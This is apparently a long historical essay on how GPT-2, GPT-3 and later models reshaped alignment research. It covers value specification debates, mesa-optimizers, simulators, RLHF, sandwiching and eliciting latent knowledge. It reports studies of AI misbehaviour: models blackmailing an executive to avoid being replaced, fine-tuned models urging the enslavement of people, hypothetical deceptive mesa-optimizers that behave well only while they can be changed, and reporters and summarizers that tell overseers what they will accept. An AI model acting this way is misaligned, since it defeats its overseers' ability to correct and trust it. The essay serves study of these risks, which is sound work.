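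Yudkowsky replied that he had always separated what an AI can predict from what it prefers, and had never thought that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict people's approval. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, and nobody knows how to reliably put even something simple there. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need them, but progress on bearings is no reason to expect that anyone will build one. In May 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that people were misrepresenting it, and that its central example wasn't an AI.

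Soares objected instead that the hard part of value specification was naming something that stays good when a very powerful optimizer pursues it, and that answering moral dilemmas as well as a person does not achieve this. Barnett considered that standard unreasonably high. The 2007 story was about capturing the judgments an ordinary owner would make, and he thought GPT-4 could already make them almost as well as an ordinary person.

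Another reader summarized Barnett's position as a short program that calls GPT and asks it what's good. A sceptic replied that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, and that nobody thinks this solves alignment. A third reader thought the comparison unfair because a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the AI and contribute its knowledge to every decision.

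Yudkowsky replied to such proposals that nobody can simply plug a function into an AI. The function has to exist physically, perhaps as a person pressing a button, and the AI may discover that drugging the person also gets the button pressed. This is the same pointers problem as in the example with the pictures. Barnett replied that checking an answer tends to be easier than producing one, and that people could use other software to help them check without losing control.

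Both sides can quote MIRI's earlier writing. Its technical agenda called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out the operators' full intentions for a machine, and so proposed learning them from data. It also warned that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals must still be built to pursue them. Another critic found an old comment in which Yudkowsky imagined an AI with two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house. One plan would destroy her music collection, and he asked whether the AI would know that the music was valuable. Soares agreed that GPT-3 could already solve such problems and that AIs would learn a pretty good concept of what people want without much trouble.

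Barnett was right that one expected difficulty had largely disappeared. An AI far from superhuman can now fill in most of what a short instruction leaves out, and MIRI's writers had not planned for that. But they were right that their case had never rested entirely on that difficulty. Soares counted choosing a target as less than a fifth of the problem.

A year later, Barnett restated his point. He wrote that around 2015, people on LessWrong commonly imagined an AI that would pursue a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, but that language models usually do what their users mean. This is evidence about how the models behave as well as what they know, which Yudkowsky's distinction between prediction and preference tends to obscure. But it is evidence only about systems that people can still check and correct.

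### Making the concept govern behaviour

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. The fine-tuned model then answered some unrelated questions by saying that AIs should enslave people or by giving dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers selected, where the original model gave none, and about 6% of the time on a broader set.

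The same code did not have this effect when the requests in the training examples explained that it was for a security class. The model seems to have learned something closer to "be a malicious assistant" than to "write insecure code". A few thousand narrow examples had selected a broad concept that the model already had. Wentworth had hoped that data about human wishes would select human values in much the same way, but here the examples selected the wrong concept, and nobody had meant them to.

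In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity in such models that was associated with morally dubious characters in the training text and could predict whether a model would misbehave in this way. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

Yudkowsky hadn't expected this result and called it possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. He thought it suggested that good things, even secure code, had become tangled together in the model as one central preference. If so, developers may not have to instil each part of human values separately. But that preference would also be fragile, since training on 6,000 coding examples can reverse it.

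Lynch and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic found a clearer case of models that know what people disapprove of and do it anyway. In *Agentic Misalignment* they put sixteen models from several developers into a simulated company, where each model learned from emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. Explicit instructions not to do such things cut the rate to 37%. Some models noted in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead, so ignorance of human values can't explain the behaviour. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, so the percentages don't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use.

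Anthropic trains its models partly with a written constitution, a list of principles in ordinary language. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) describes a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles, then judges which answers fit them better. Those judgments serve as training data. A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" would have been useless to the Outcome Pump, but it works on a language model because the model already has a concept of harm. A constitution is therefore a very literal form of value pointing.

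The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is much longer, and most of it explains reasons. In it, Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, to put support for human oversight above its own ethical judgment. Anthropic says this is because its training methods are imperfect, and a model could end up with mistaken values without being aware of it. The company evidently doesn't assume that its document will select the right concept.

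Yudkowsky and Soares would not trust such a method with a superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), they argue that developers grow AIs rather than design them, and that training for good behaviour does not make an AI want what its trainers had in mind. They compare this to evolution, which shaped people to seek energy-rich food, but people came to like the taste of sugar and invented sweeteners with no calories. Nobody could have predicted sucralose from that selection process, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's preferences to be at least as strange. Understanding what evolution favoured has not made people want it. The analogy is weaker on one point, because language models understand what people mean by "kind" or "honest" before anyone trains them to behave that way, while evolution never had a learner that already understood the goal.

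*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares, accepts that AIs may have alien motivations but questions whether this makes them unsafe. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, yet they can be reliable enough for real use, even on pictures unlike those they trained on. Aligning an AI with strange motivations might be similar. The essay still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down chances to take power. It argues that developers who have to rely on this with early generations of AI should move quickly to some other arrangement.

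## Whether a scaled text predictor would have goals of its own

Arguments about an AI's alien motivations depend on its having motivations, and these were hard to find in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Before 2019, researchers mostly pictured general AI as an agent that maximises expected utility. GPT-2 was trained to minimise a number called its loss, but the training program did the minimising, by adjusting the model's weights. After training, the loss is no longer computed, and the model only turns a text into probabilities for the next token.

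A forum question about GPT-3, *Is the work on AI alignment relevant to GPT*, described safety researchers as writing about an AI's utility function, its capacity to deceive, and its ability to escape its keepers by simulating them. The asker could see none of this in GPT-3. One comment compared some safety work to Greek philosophers' theories of the gods, which would be of little use if gods appeared who were nothing like Zeus and Athena.

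### An imitator instead of an agent

In the LessWrong post *Implications of GPT-2*, Gurkenglas (2019) saw the lack of goals as an opportunity. The post described language models as a source of superintelligence that "doesn't automatically run into utility maximizers" and proposed using them for safety research. A language model would write one side of a Turing test, and a human judge would write the other. If a future model passed, people could have it imitate large numbers of AI safety researchers.

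The plan relied on HCH, Christiano's scheme in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. If each imitated researcher passes on ten smaller questions, and the chain stops after three rounds, one question takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 imitations. That is feasible because generating text takes far less computing power than training the model. Gurkenglas thought such a group could solve the alignment problem if people could solve it at all.

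The imitations would be clever for the same reason GPT-2's sentences were grammatical. Some of what people write online is intelligent, and a model can better predict a speaker's next sentence if it has picked up how intelligent the speaker is. A model that was bad at this would produce buzzwords. GPT-2 was far from passing the test, and one commenter at first felt sure that it couldn't sort a list of four numbers.

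Another reader asked whether a network trained to minimise a loss is a utility maximiser after all. Gurkenglas replied that a maximiser chooses actions by predicting their results, while training only adjusts the weights and involves no model of the world. A reader pointed out that the weights might come to contain such a model, and Gurkenglas gave up that part of the argument.

In a stranger scenario, training leaves a very capable model with the aim of achieving a low loss on whatever it is currently predicting. The model might then produce an output that causes people to run it many more times, in situations that it can't tell apart from the present one and in which its predictions are perfect. Gurkenglas answered that a model's predictions don't affect which texts it is trained on next, so training would discourage any such habit.

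Training penalizes a model for favoring a word because it leads to easier text. Suppose that 60% of the training texts with a certain opening continue with word A, after which they are hard to predict, and 40% continue with word B, after which they are easy. A model that gives A 60% and B 40% has an average loss of 0.67 on that word. A model that favors the easy texts and gives B 99% has an average loss of 2.77. This doesn't lower its loss on later words, because the training text is already written and the model's prediction can't change it.

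This reasoning covers only training. When a finished model generates text, its own words become part of the text it continues, so a habit of steering the text could make later words easier to predict. Training neither penalises nor rewards such a habit. The reader who raised the scenario eventually decided it was better described as a problem of "inner optimizers", meaning systems with aims of their own that arise inside a network during training. Gurkenglas had made an exception for those too.

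### Why good imitation proves little about the inside

orthonormal, who thought GPT-6 or GPT-7 might be enough for transformative AI, distrusted imitation for a more general reason. A mimic resembles its model outwardly, while its insides may be alien, so good imitation in training is weak evidence about how it will behave anywhere else. A hoverfly has the stripes of a wasp, for example, and a bird that goes by the stripes will be wrong about the sting.

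One answer to the forum question about GPT-3 put the same problem in terms of prediction. For any set of texts, infinitely many models of the world predict it equally well but make different predictions about what comes next. Training selects one according to preferences that nobody designed or could describe. The person answering was fairly confident that a large enough GPT, trained for long enough, would end up with a very good model of the world, but much less sure that it would pursue goals. Another comment likened training to breeding hens for egg production and getting hens that kill each other in the cage.

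A sceptic in the same discussion compared warnings about GPT-3 to a deliberately silly warning that a graphing calculator is safe only because it is too stupid to see that murdering its owner would help it multiply numbers. Words like "goal" and "stupid" plainly don't apply to a calculator, and the sceptic suspected that they were also misused, less obviously, in warnings about GPT-3.

The reply to the calculator comparison was that engineers know what a calculator does because they programmed its calculations, whereas all anyone knew about GPT-3 was that training had strengthened whatever predicted the next word. This answers the comparison but doesn't settle whether GPT-3 had goals. Not knowing what is inside a network is a reason to look, but it isn't evidence of a goal.

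### Mesa-optimizers and in-context learning

The 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, introduced the theory of inner optimizers. It used the name mesa-optimizer for a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the goal it was trained for. For example, if engineers train a robot to find the ticket office in railway stations where it is always under a clock, a robot that searches for clocks will do as well in training as one that searches for ticket offices. But in a station where the clock hangs over the tracks, the robot that searches for clocks will walk onto the tracks.

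A mesa-optimizer that understood it was in training would be worse, because it would have a reason to behave as its trainers wished while they could still change it. They could therefore learn nothing about its goal from its good behaviour.

GPT-3's in-context learning worried some people. If Gwern was right that GPT-3 had learned to learn, then one learning process had produced another that nobody designed. Perhaps training could produce the pursuit of goals in the same way.

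But a system can adapt to examples without searching for ways to bring anything about. For example, the induction heads that researchers later found in transformers only make patterns from earlier in the text more likely to recur, which is not planning. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat accounting for these heads as the minimum for any theory of large language models. They list nine things such a model might be, all compatible with good performance, including a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator that picks from a repertoire of people, an agent minimising its loss, and a deceptive agent trying to gain power in the world.

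"Conditioning Predictive Models" gives the most weight to the possibility that a language model is a predictive model of the world. Such a model has an internal picture of the world and predicts what a "camera" would record, where the camera is the whole process that turns events into web pages and then into training data. The paper assumes that the model makes each output the best prediction it can, without choosing early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. A model like that would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it were predicting an agent that would do so.

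They also argue that because prediction is a simple objective, training is more likely to instil it correctly than any other goal they know of. This is a reason for hope about models trained only on text, but it depends on a guess about which systems training tends to find. The answer to the forum question had already pointed out how little anyone knew about that.

### A simple agent with a language model inside it

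Connor Leahy is a machine learning researcher who helped start EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build an open version of GPT-3. He described a danger that doesn't require the language model to have goals. According to *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a large enough transformer could serve as the world model of an otherwise dumb and simple reinforcement learning agent, which could then quickly learn to do dangerous things.

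Reinforcement learning is normally slow because a program has to try an action to find out what it does. With a good language model, the program could do most of its trying in text:

1. It describes its situation and has the model list things it could do.
2. For each of these, it has the model predict what would happen next, and what could be done after that.
3. It scores the predicted outcomes by its goal, such as the number of paperclips it would own.
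4. It takes the first step of the best plan, adds the result to its description, and starts again.

With ten options at each of five steps, there are 100,000 plans. No program could try them all in the real world, but it could use the model's predictions to search through the promising ones. The goal is in the scoring rule, which may be a single line of code, and the model supplies only predictions. This is why the scenario worried people who were quite sure that GPT-3 had no goals.

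The scenario's second step is weak because a language model predicts what people would write about a plan, which can differ greatly from what would happen if somebody carried it out. People seldom write about the dull reasons plans fail. The third step runs into the pointers problem. As Hubinger and colleagues note, a planner that always picks the action predicted to lead to the most happy people may pick one after which they merely look happy on camera. Better prediction would fix the second step but not the third, so the scenario gets more dangerous as models improve.

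*How I'm thinking about GPT-N* mostly argues against worrying, but it calls Leahy's argument very important. It also reports that Yudkowsky thought GPT-N plus "a few other things" could lead to AI that threatens human existence, though its author had not seen anybody defend the general idea in detail. AISafety.info's *How can progress in non-agentic LLMs lead to capable AI agents* describes Leahy's scenario and another, in which a mesa-optimizer arises inside the world model and influences the world through the model's outputs. The page calls the second scenario somewhat speculative, which seems fair.

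Leahy thought the simple learner might not be necessary. In a 2021 interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Currents 033*), he imagined telling an enormous model, perhaps with a quadrillion parameters, that it was a paperclip maximizer, an AI whose goal is to turn everything into paperclips. If the prompt then asked for its next actions, the model might simply act like one. He gave a 10 to 30% chance that the first transformative AI would be a very large pre-trained model of this general kind.

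He saw GPT-3 as a role-player. Two of his friends had improved its translations by attributing them in the prompt to a masterful French translator, and found that the translations got worse without the word "masterful". He also valued GPT-3 for experiments because it was not yet dangerous.

### Whether alignment and capability rise together

If a model takes its goal from the prompt, a more capable model might follow the user's wishes better simply because it interprets the prompt better. Sammy Martin and Daniel Kokotajlo debated whether alignment improves with capability in this way, and both used GPT-3 as their example.

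In one example, GPT-3's greater ability also made it better at doing what the user wanted. A friend of Leahy's was making a video game set in dreams and needed names for the characters. With GPT-2, he had to supply a list of names and hope that the model would continue it. With GPT-3, he could describe the dream, say that a list of characters followed, and fairly reliably get suitable names.

But the most likely continuation of a text can be something the user doesn't want, and the gap between the code Codex could write and the buggy code it did write had widened as the models grew. Capability and alignment rise together in tasks like naming characters, where the user wants the most plausible text, but diverge when the user wants the truth or working software and the prompt makes something else more plausible. Neither GPT-3 nor Codex could act on the world by itself, so both examples are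 about how helpful a model is and are little evidence of whether it would be safe with power.

### Simulators

In 2022 janus published *Simulators*, an essay proposing that GPT was not an agent and that people were confusing the model with the characters in its text, which janus called simulacra. The essay compared GPT to the laws of physics, which govern both a rock and an animal looking for food but have no goals themselves. The characters are like the animal. On this view, a model trained only to predict can simulate agents with any goals, up to the limit of its own capabilities.

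In *Janus Simulators*, Scott Alexander contrasted the essay with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about oracles, AIs that only answer questions. Bostrom had argued that an oracle might behave like an agent whose goal is to answer questions. It might take over the world to get more computing power, or even reduce the universe to a uniform goo so that "a uniform goo" would be the right answer to every question. Alexander had never been able to decide whether such scenarios were too silly to take seriously, but he thought that GPT "just genuinely isn't an agent". He argued that when GPT outputs the statement that it is a language model, it is doing the same thing as when it plays Darth Vader.

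The account explains why GPT-3 could be a helpful assistant in one prompt and a liar in the next, which is hard to reconcile with the model having one settled goal. Much of the danger remains, though, because a model simulating a schemer can produce a real scheme. The account also raises a problem for Gurkenglas's plan to imitate safety researchers. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the model might predict the output of another AI when its users think it is predicting a person.

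Suppose a model gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that a research paper in a certain style had a human author. Its users then write a prompt describing work so advanced that an AI would be 5,000 times as likely as a person to have produced it. The odds are now 5 to 1 that an AI wrote the paper, and they rise further if users ask for more advanced research. The model will mostly predict what that AI would write, including anything harmful it would slip into the paper.

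Hubinger and colleagues think users can often avoid this by wording the prompt so that a human author stays likely. They consider this approach the safest known way to get work from language models at or slightly above human level. When a model reasons in writing, its users can likewise trust the reasoning only if the reasoner it is predicting is trustworthy.

### From predictors to trained agents

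By 2026 the leading systems are language models that developers have trained further as agents to carry out long tasks with software tools. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, which removes the protection in the example with words A and B. Steering was useless there because somebody had already written the rest of the page. In reinforcement learning the model writes the page itself and is scored on the result, so training strengthens early choices that lead to a high score later. Hubinger and colleagues were already unsure in 2023 whether "predictive model" was still the best description of models trained on human feedback.

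In Leahy's scenario, a small learner consulted a fixed language model. Developers mostly did something simpler and trained the language model itself, so any goals it acquires are mixed in with its knowledge, and engineers cannot read them off a scoring rule. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini preferred another design. Their paper *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* describes programs that repeatedly call a language model and keep their goals in ordinary language, where people can read them.

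Their argument depends on the written goal driving the behaviour, and Anthropic's experiment with the simulated company is evidence that it may not. Nobody had asked Claude Opus 4 to protect its position, yet it usually resorted to blackmail. This is consistent with the model having an aim of its own, but also with it simulating a familiar kind of story. Fiction is full of AIs that resist being switched off, and the scenario, with its threat and secret affair, reads a lot like fiction.

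Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, however, found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore models that had turned malicious after narrow fine-tuning. This is roughly what one would expect from janus's account, because a role should be easier to swap than a settled goal. But fine-tuning had only just installed the role in this experiment, so the result is weaker evidence about aims that a model might pick up over months of reinforcement learning.

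## How research plans changed from 2019 to 2021

Before GPT-2, safety researchers who tested ideas on working systems mostly used game-playing programs and simulated robots. Language models produced sentences, which people could judge for honesty or usefulness as well as skill. By the end of 2021, several groups had switched to studying language models, though not all of them cited GPT-2 or GPT-3 as the reason.

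| Who | Earlier work | New work | Were language models the stated reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety team | Learning what people prefer in games and robotics | Training GPT-2 on people's choices (September 2019) | Yes |
| Evan Hubinger | Theory of mesa-optimizers | Comparing 11 plans for safe AI (May 2020) | No, machine learning in general |
| MIRI's leaders | Looking for a new basis for AI | Stories annotated with the author's thoughts (November 2021) | Yes for the new work, no for dropping the old |
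| Ajeya Cotra | Forecasting | Getting models like GPT-3 to use what they know (March 2021) | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | Aligning language models at OpenAI | Getting any predictor to report what it knows (December 2021) | No |
| Anthropic's founders | GPT-3 and the scaling formulas at OpenAI | A helpful, honest and harmless assistant (December 2021) | Yes |

### GPT-2 trained on people's choices

Before GPT-2, OpenAI's safety team had a method for training programs on human preferences. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues showed people short clips of Atari games and simulated robots, asked which clip was better, and trained a program to do more of what people chose. In 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tried the method on the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

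The team explained its move from games and robots to language in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). Games and robots don't capture the complexity of language, and the team's longer-term plans depended on language. One of these plans was amplification, Christiano's scheme for building up a reward in stages by having people and AIs work out decisions together. Another was debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides who won.

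The training had three steps:

1. GPT-2 writes four continuations of a text, and a hired labeller picks the best.
2. A second network, the reward model, starts from GPT-2's weights and learns to predict the labellers' picks by giving each continuation a score, r.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts GPT-2 to write continuations that the reward model scores highly.

If the labeller picks continuation b, the reward model's loss is:

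−log ( e^r(b) / Σ e^r(i) )

The sum runs over all four continuations. If they score 2, 1, 0 and 0 and the labeller picks the first, the reward model gives that pick a probability of 7.39 / 12.11, or 61%, for a loss of 0.49. Raising the first score or lowering the others reduces the loss.

In the third step, a model that chases the score alone soon stops writing English. In a trial without any safeguard, it wrote "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original GPT-2. If ρ is the probability that the original model gives a continuation and π is the probability that the adjusted model gives it, the model trains on:

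R = r − β × log(π / ρ)

The number β sets how strongly the reward penalizes drift. A model would maximize this reward by multiplying each continuation's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. With β at 0.1, which the team used for news summaries, if one continuation scores 0.3 more than another, its probability relative to the other rises about 20-fold. A continuation that the original GPT-2 would almost never write stays rare unless it scores extremely well.

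For simple matters of style, the method needed little data. After 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for vivid description. Using 20,000 comparisons brought no clear improvement.

Training the model to summarize took 60,000 comparisons, and it learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Copying kept the summaries mostly accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of each for the original GPT-2.

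The labellers preferred these summaries to ones that people had written, by 96% to 4% for Reddit posts and 84% to 16% for news. But they liked summaries that just copied the first three sentences of the source even more. The researchers thought the human summaries were better. They suspected that labellers who wanted to work quickly were checking whether a summary copied the source, since a copied sentence is rarely false. The training had produced summaries that the labellers would rate highly instead of the ones the researchers wanted. A year later, Wentworth wrote that he expected alignment by default to go wrong in the same way.

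One training run went wrong in a different way, because a bug the researchers introduced while reorganising their code reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, since the model would also have been rewarded for drifting away from English. But the bug reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting too, so the text stayed fluent while training pushed the model toward the lowest possible scores. The labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the run had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop training, much as Toyota's workers can stop the assembly line by pulling a cord.

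The bug illustrates the difference between having a concept of what people want and pursuing it. The model could be so reliably offensive only because the reward model had learned what offends people.

### Hubinger's comparison of eleven plans

Evan Hubinger, by then a researcher at MIRI, first posted *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* in May 2020, within days of the GPT-3 paper, so GPT-3 can hardly have prompted it. He covered only plans that build advanced AI by machine learning as people already practised it, which is Christiano's assumption of prosaic AGI, and he called his collection an explanation of the leading prosaic proposals. He left out plans to find a different basis for AI, to gain a decisive advantage from some other technology, or to persuade the world not to build advanced AI.

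He put the same four questions to each plan:

- *Outer alignment.* Would people be happy with a system that really pursued the goal it is trained on?
- *Inner alignment.* Will the trained system pursue that goal, or some other goal that scored just as well in training?
- *Training competitiveness.* Can a developer build the system this way without falling behind its rivals?
- *Performance competitiveness.* Would the finished system do the jobs that people want advanced AI for?

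Microscope AI, one of the eleven plans, gives up some usefulness for safety. Developers train a network only to predict, study its insides to find out what it has learned, and then use that knowledge themselves. They never put the network in charge of anything, so a wrong goal could do less damage. But a company that wants an AI to run its factories would get only knowledge that its own staff must apply, and may buy from a competitor instead. The plan also needs tools for studying a network's insides, which nobody had in 2020.

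Asking about competitiveness was a change for someone at MIRI, where researchers usually asked whether a method would be safe at any level of ability. The concern with competitiveness follows from Christiano's worry that developers who skimped on safety would overtake everyone else.

### MIRI gives up its main project

Since 2017 MIRI had been looking, mostly in secret, for a way to build advanced AI without gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used to train GPT-2 and GPT-3. Nate Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020) that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He couldn't tell whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong.

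Part of the reason was that Soares thought the work was moving too slowly, given how far off AGI might be and how hard alignment looked. He did not mention language models. GPT-3 may have shortened his estimate of the time left, but MIRI had already admitted disappointing results in December 2019, before GPT-3 existed. MIRI did not adopt other groups' approaches. Its leaders remained pessimistic about most other proposals and expected their next projects to look unlike the popular ones. Some staff left, and the more public theoretical work on agents continued.

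Outsiders saw a larger change. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* describes MIRI as shifting towards the alignment of transformers because of OpenAI's work. The evidence for this shift is weaker in 2020 than in 2021. In November 2021, MIRI offered $200,000 in prizes for transcripts of text adventure games in which the author had written down the thoughts behind every passage, and another $1 million for anyone who could produce them at scale (MIRI, 2021).

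In MIRI's sample, the player is a new student at a magical academy who hears a shout in the distance. The author's notes, which the player never sees, record that the shout comes from Morven, an aggressive fire mage who has just met a zombie. They also record that the player's roommate, Lior, recognises Morven's voice but doesn't know about the zombie. In the next passage, which follows from the notes, Lior hopes that Morven isn't about to set the academy on fire.

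MIRI planned to retrain a model like GPT-3 to do this in two stages, first predicting the next note from the story so far and then predicting the next passage from the story and the note. There were two ways to check whether the notes mattered. An untrained observer should be able to predict from the notes where the story is going. And if somebody edits the notes so that Lior does know about the zombie, Lior should say something different.

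Each transcript in MIRI's project would have 1,000 steps and about 300,000 words, mostly thoughts, and would take a skilled author around two months to write. MIRI guessed that it needed about 100 transcripts, or about 20 years of one author's work.

Many alignment plans assume that people will be able to follow an AI's reasoning well enough to notice deception. Soares had little hope for such plans, but he and Yudkowsky wanted evidence about whether existing models could reason in a way people could follow at all. They chose stories because AI systems were best at producing English prose. Language models were therefore one reason for MIRI's work this time. Soares also hoped the prizes would help find people capable of running projects, because he considered the shortage of such people MIRI's main bottleneck.

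### Getting a model to use what it knows

In March 2021, six months after her forecast of transformative AI came out, Cotra posted *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, which drew a research plan from GPT-3. Her example was medical advice. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about illness, and she thought it could probably give better advice than strangers on Reddit. But when someone described their symptoms to it, it played what she called "a strange improv game" and imitated a random internet user.

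She called a model narrowly superhuman if it could outdo the people training it at a particular task. She was interested in models for "fuzzy" tasks, like giving health advice, where no program can compute the score and the people giving feedback may not recognise the best answer. That excluded DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go better than any person, because the rules of Go determine the winner and training needs no human judgment.

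The experiments she proposed are known as sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people:

1. Researchers pick a task at which the model could do better than ordinary people, but at which experts are better still.
2. Ordinary people train the model, using whatever method the researchers want to test. The experts take no part and supply no data.
3. The experts judge the result.

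Suppose a model gives good medical answers 60% of the time when ordinary people train it with simple ratings, and 80% of the time when doctors train it. A new method that lets ordinary people reach 75% would close three quarters of the gap. Such experiments are practice for a time when models are better than everyone and no expert can check them.

A reader suggested that researchers could easily create the lower group by giving people who could do the task too little time or too few facts. In a later plan for such an experiment, labellers judge answers about a research paper after reading only its abstract, while the model reads the whole paper.

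One commenter doubted that the problem could be solved, because people have had it for centuries. A business owner who needs a contract doesn't know the law, and her lawyer doesn't know exactly what she wants. If there were a good way for them to do as well as a business owner who is also a contract expert, somebody would probably have found it. Another commenter worried that the problem could be too easy, since a researcher could get good medical advice out of GPT-3 by fine-tuning it on expert medical writing. Cotra's rule against expert data excludes that solution, but a demonstration in medicine could still look impressive without helping with any task that has no experts.

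Yudkowsky, who had read a draft, liked the question better than the method. GPT-3 had a lot of medical knowledge, but nobody knew where in the network it was or how to make the network apply it. He wanted researchers to look for that knowledge instead of only improving the training signals without looking inside the model. Hubinger agreed, and thought research on making language models transparent was the most valuable kind in ordinary machine learning. Cotra was open to this but didn't find it easy to imagine such a project, whereas anyone can tell whether sandwiching has worked.

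Cotra was giving her own views, not those of her employer, Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy was still very uncertain whether to make this work a priority and was not taking grant applications for it.

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). That December he, Cotra and their colleague Mark Xu published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which considers an extreme case of Cotra's question about GPT-3. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. The AI can predict what the camera will show after any action it takes. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The people watching would still see a diamond, though the AI's internal model of the vault may include the theft.

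The researchers imagine training a second system, a reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can only train it on cases where people know the answer. At least two reporters would do perfectly on those:

- One translates what the AI knows into plain English.
- The other works out what a person watching the camera would believe, and gives that as the answer.

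If people answer all 10,000 training questions correctly, both reporters score 10,000 out of 10,000, so the scores can't favour the honest one. The reporters disagree only when the camera footage misleads people, and in those cases people can't supply the right answer. More data of the same kind doesn't help, as in Wentworth's example of the unreported genocide.

At ARC, one person proposed a training method and another looked for a plausible way it could fail. If they found one, ARC dropped the method. This standard was deliberately strict. ARC offered prizes for new ideas in early 2022 and received 197 proposals, but none solved the problem. Many machine learning researchers preferred experiments, because a method that fails in some conceivable case might still work on the networks developers actually build. ARC replied that a method that only usually works is hard to trust with a system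 nobody can check.

The example uses a camera for simplicity, but the argument applies to any capable predictor. ARC's case for working on the problem therefore didn't depend on language models, although the problem has the same form as GPT-3's unhelpful medical advice.

Several researchers who had worked on GPT-3 and the scaling formulas left OpenAI at about the same time and founded Anthropic. Its first large study, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), starts with a simple method. Amanda Askell and her colleagues wrote a prompt of about 4,600 words and placed it before the user's words. It contained sample conversations in which an assistant is helpful, honest and harmless. The prompt was about three times as long as the text GPT-3 could process at once, so they also trained models to behave as though the prompt were there when it wasn't, which left more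 room for other text. They tried this on models of many sizes, up to 52 billion parameters.

The main results were these:

- *Prompting.* The prompt helped larger models more than smaller ones. It also helped on tests of behaviour other than the ones its authors had in mind when they wrote it.
- *Cost.* The researchers looked for an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of ability from making a model behave better. Small models lost some ability, but the largest did not.
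- *Learning from judgments.* Training a model to rank several answers from best to worst worked much better than training it to imitate good answers, and the advantage often grew with size. Where the data only marked answers as right or wrong, telling them apart worked about as well as imitation.
- *Cheap practice data.* Public votes on sites such as Reddit gave the models a head start in ranking, so that they needed fewer comparisons from hired labellers.

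The gain from prompting is consistent with OpenAI's Codex experiment, since a larger model is better at playing whatever role the prompt sets up, whether a careful assistant or a careless programmer. Much of Anthropic's evidence on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness came from about 200 comparisons written by its own staff. These comparisons tested whether a model favoured the better of two replies, so they could provide little evidence about how a model would behave if it had something to gain by misbehaving.

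### Two opposite complaints about the division of effort

When Jones published his argument about the overhang in July 2020, a participant in the discussion complained that a lot of safety work looked suited to a hypothetical kind of AI rather than the kinds people were building. The participant was reluctant to press the criticism, having begun to worry about AI only that June. They then imagined a tiny safety organisation in 2010 that had worked only on aligning larger versions of that year's best systems. Its early results might have attracted talent and money that it could later have put into deep learning. Or it might have been a laughing stock by 2015, with a staff too committed to old methods to change.

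Another participant listed reasons why somebody could sensibly stay with the older work. They might think that prosaic alignment is hopeless, and so aim their work at worlds where AGI takes a long time. They might see no projects ready to start on. Or they might be much less productive in a new field, say 60% as productive for a long period. If p is the chance that AGI will be prosaic, and each kind of work is useful only if its kind of AI arrives, switching makes sense when:

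0.6 × p > 1 − p

That requires p to be above 62.5%. Even a researcher whose p rose from 30% to 60% after GPT-3 still had a reason not to change jobs. This may be part of why forecasts moved faster than research plans.

By January 2022, *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* suggested the reverse, that too much safety money and talent might be going to transformers. It was unclear how much of the work would carry over to whatever design replaced them, though cleaning up training data might. Universities and companies were already working on transformers, so one more grant from people worried about catastrophe would add less there than elsewhere. The post still described a substantial amount of work on transformers as justified.

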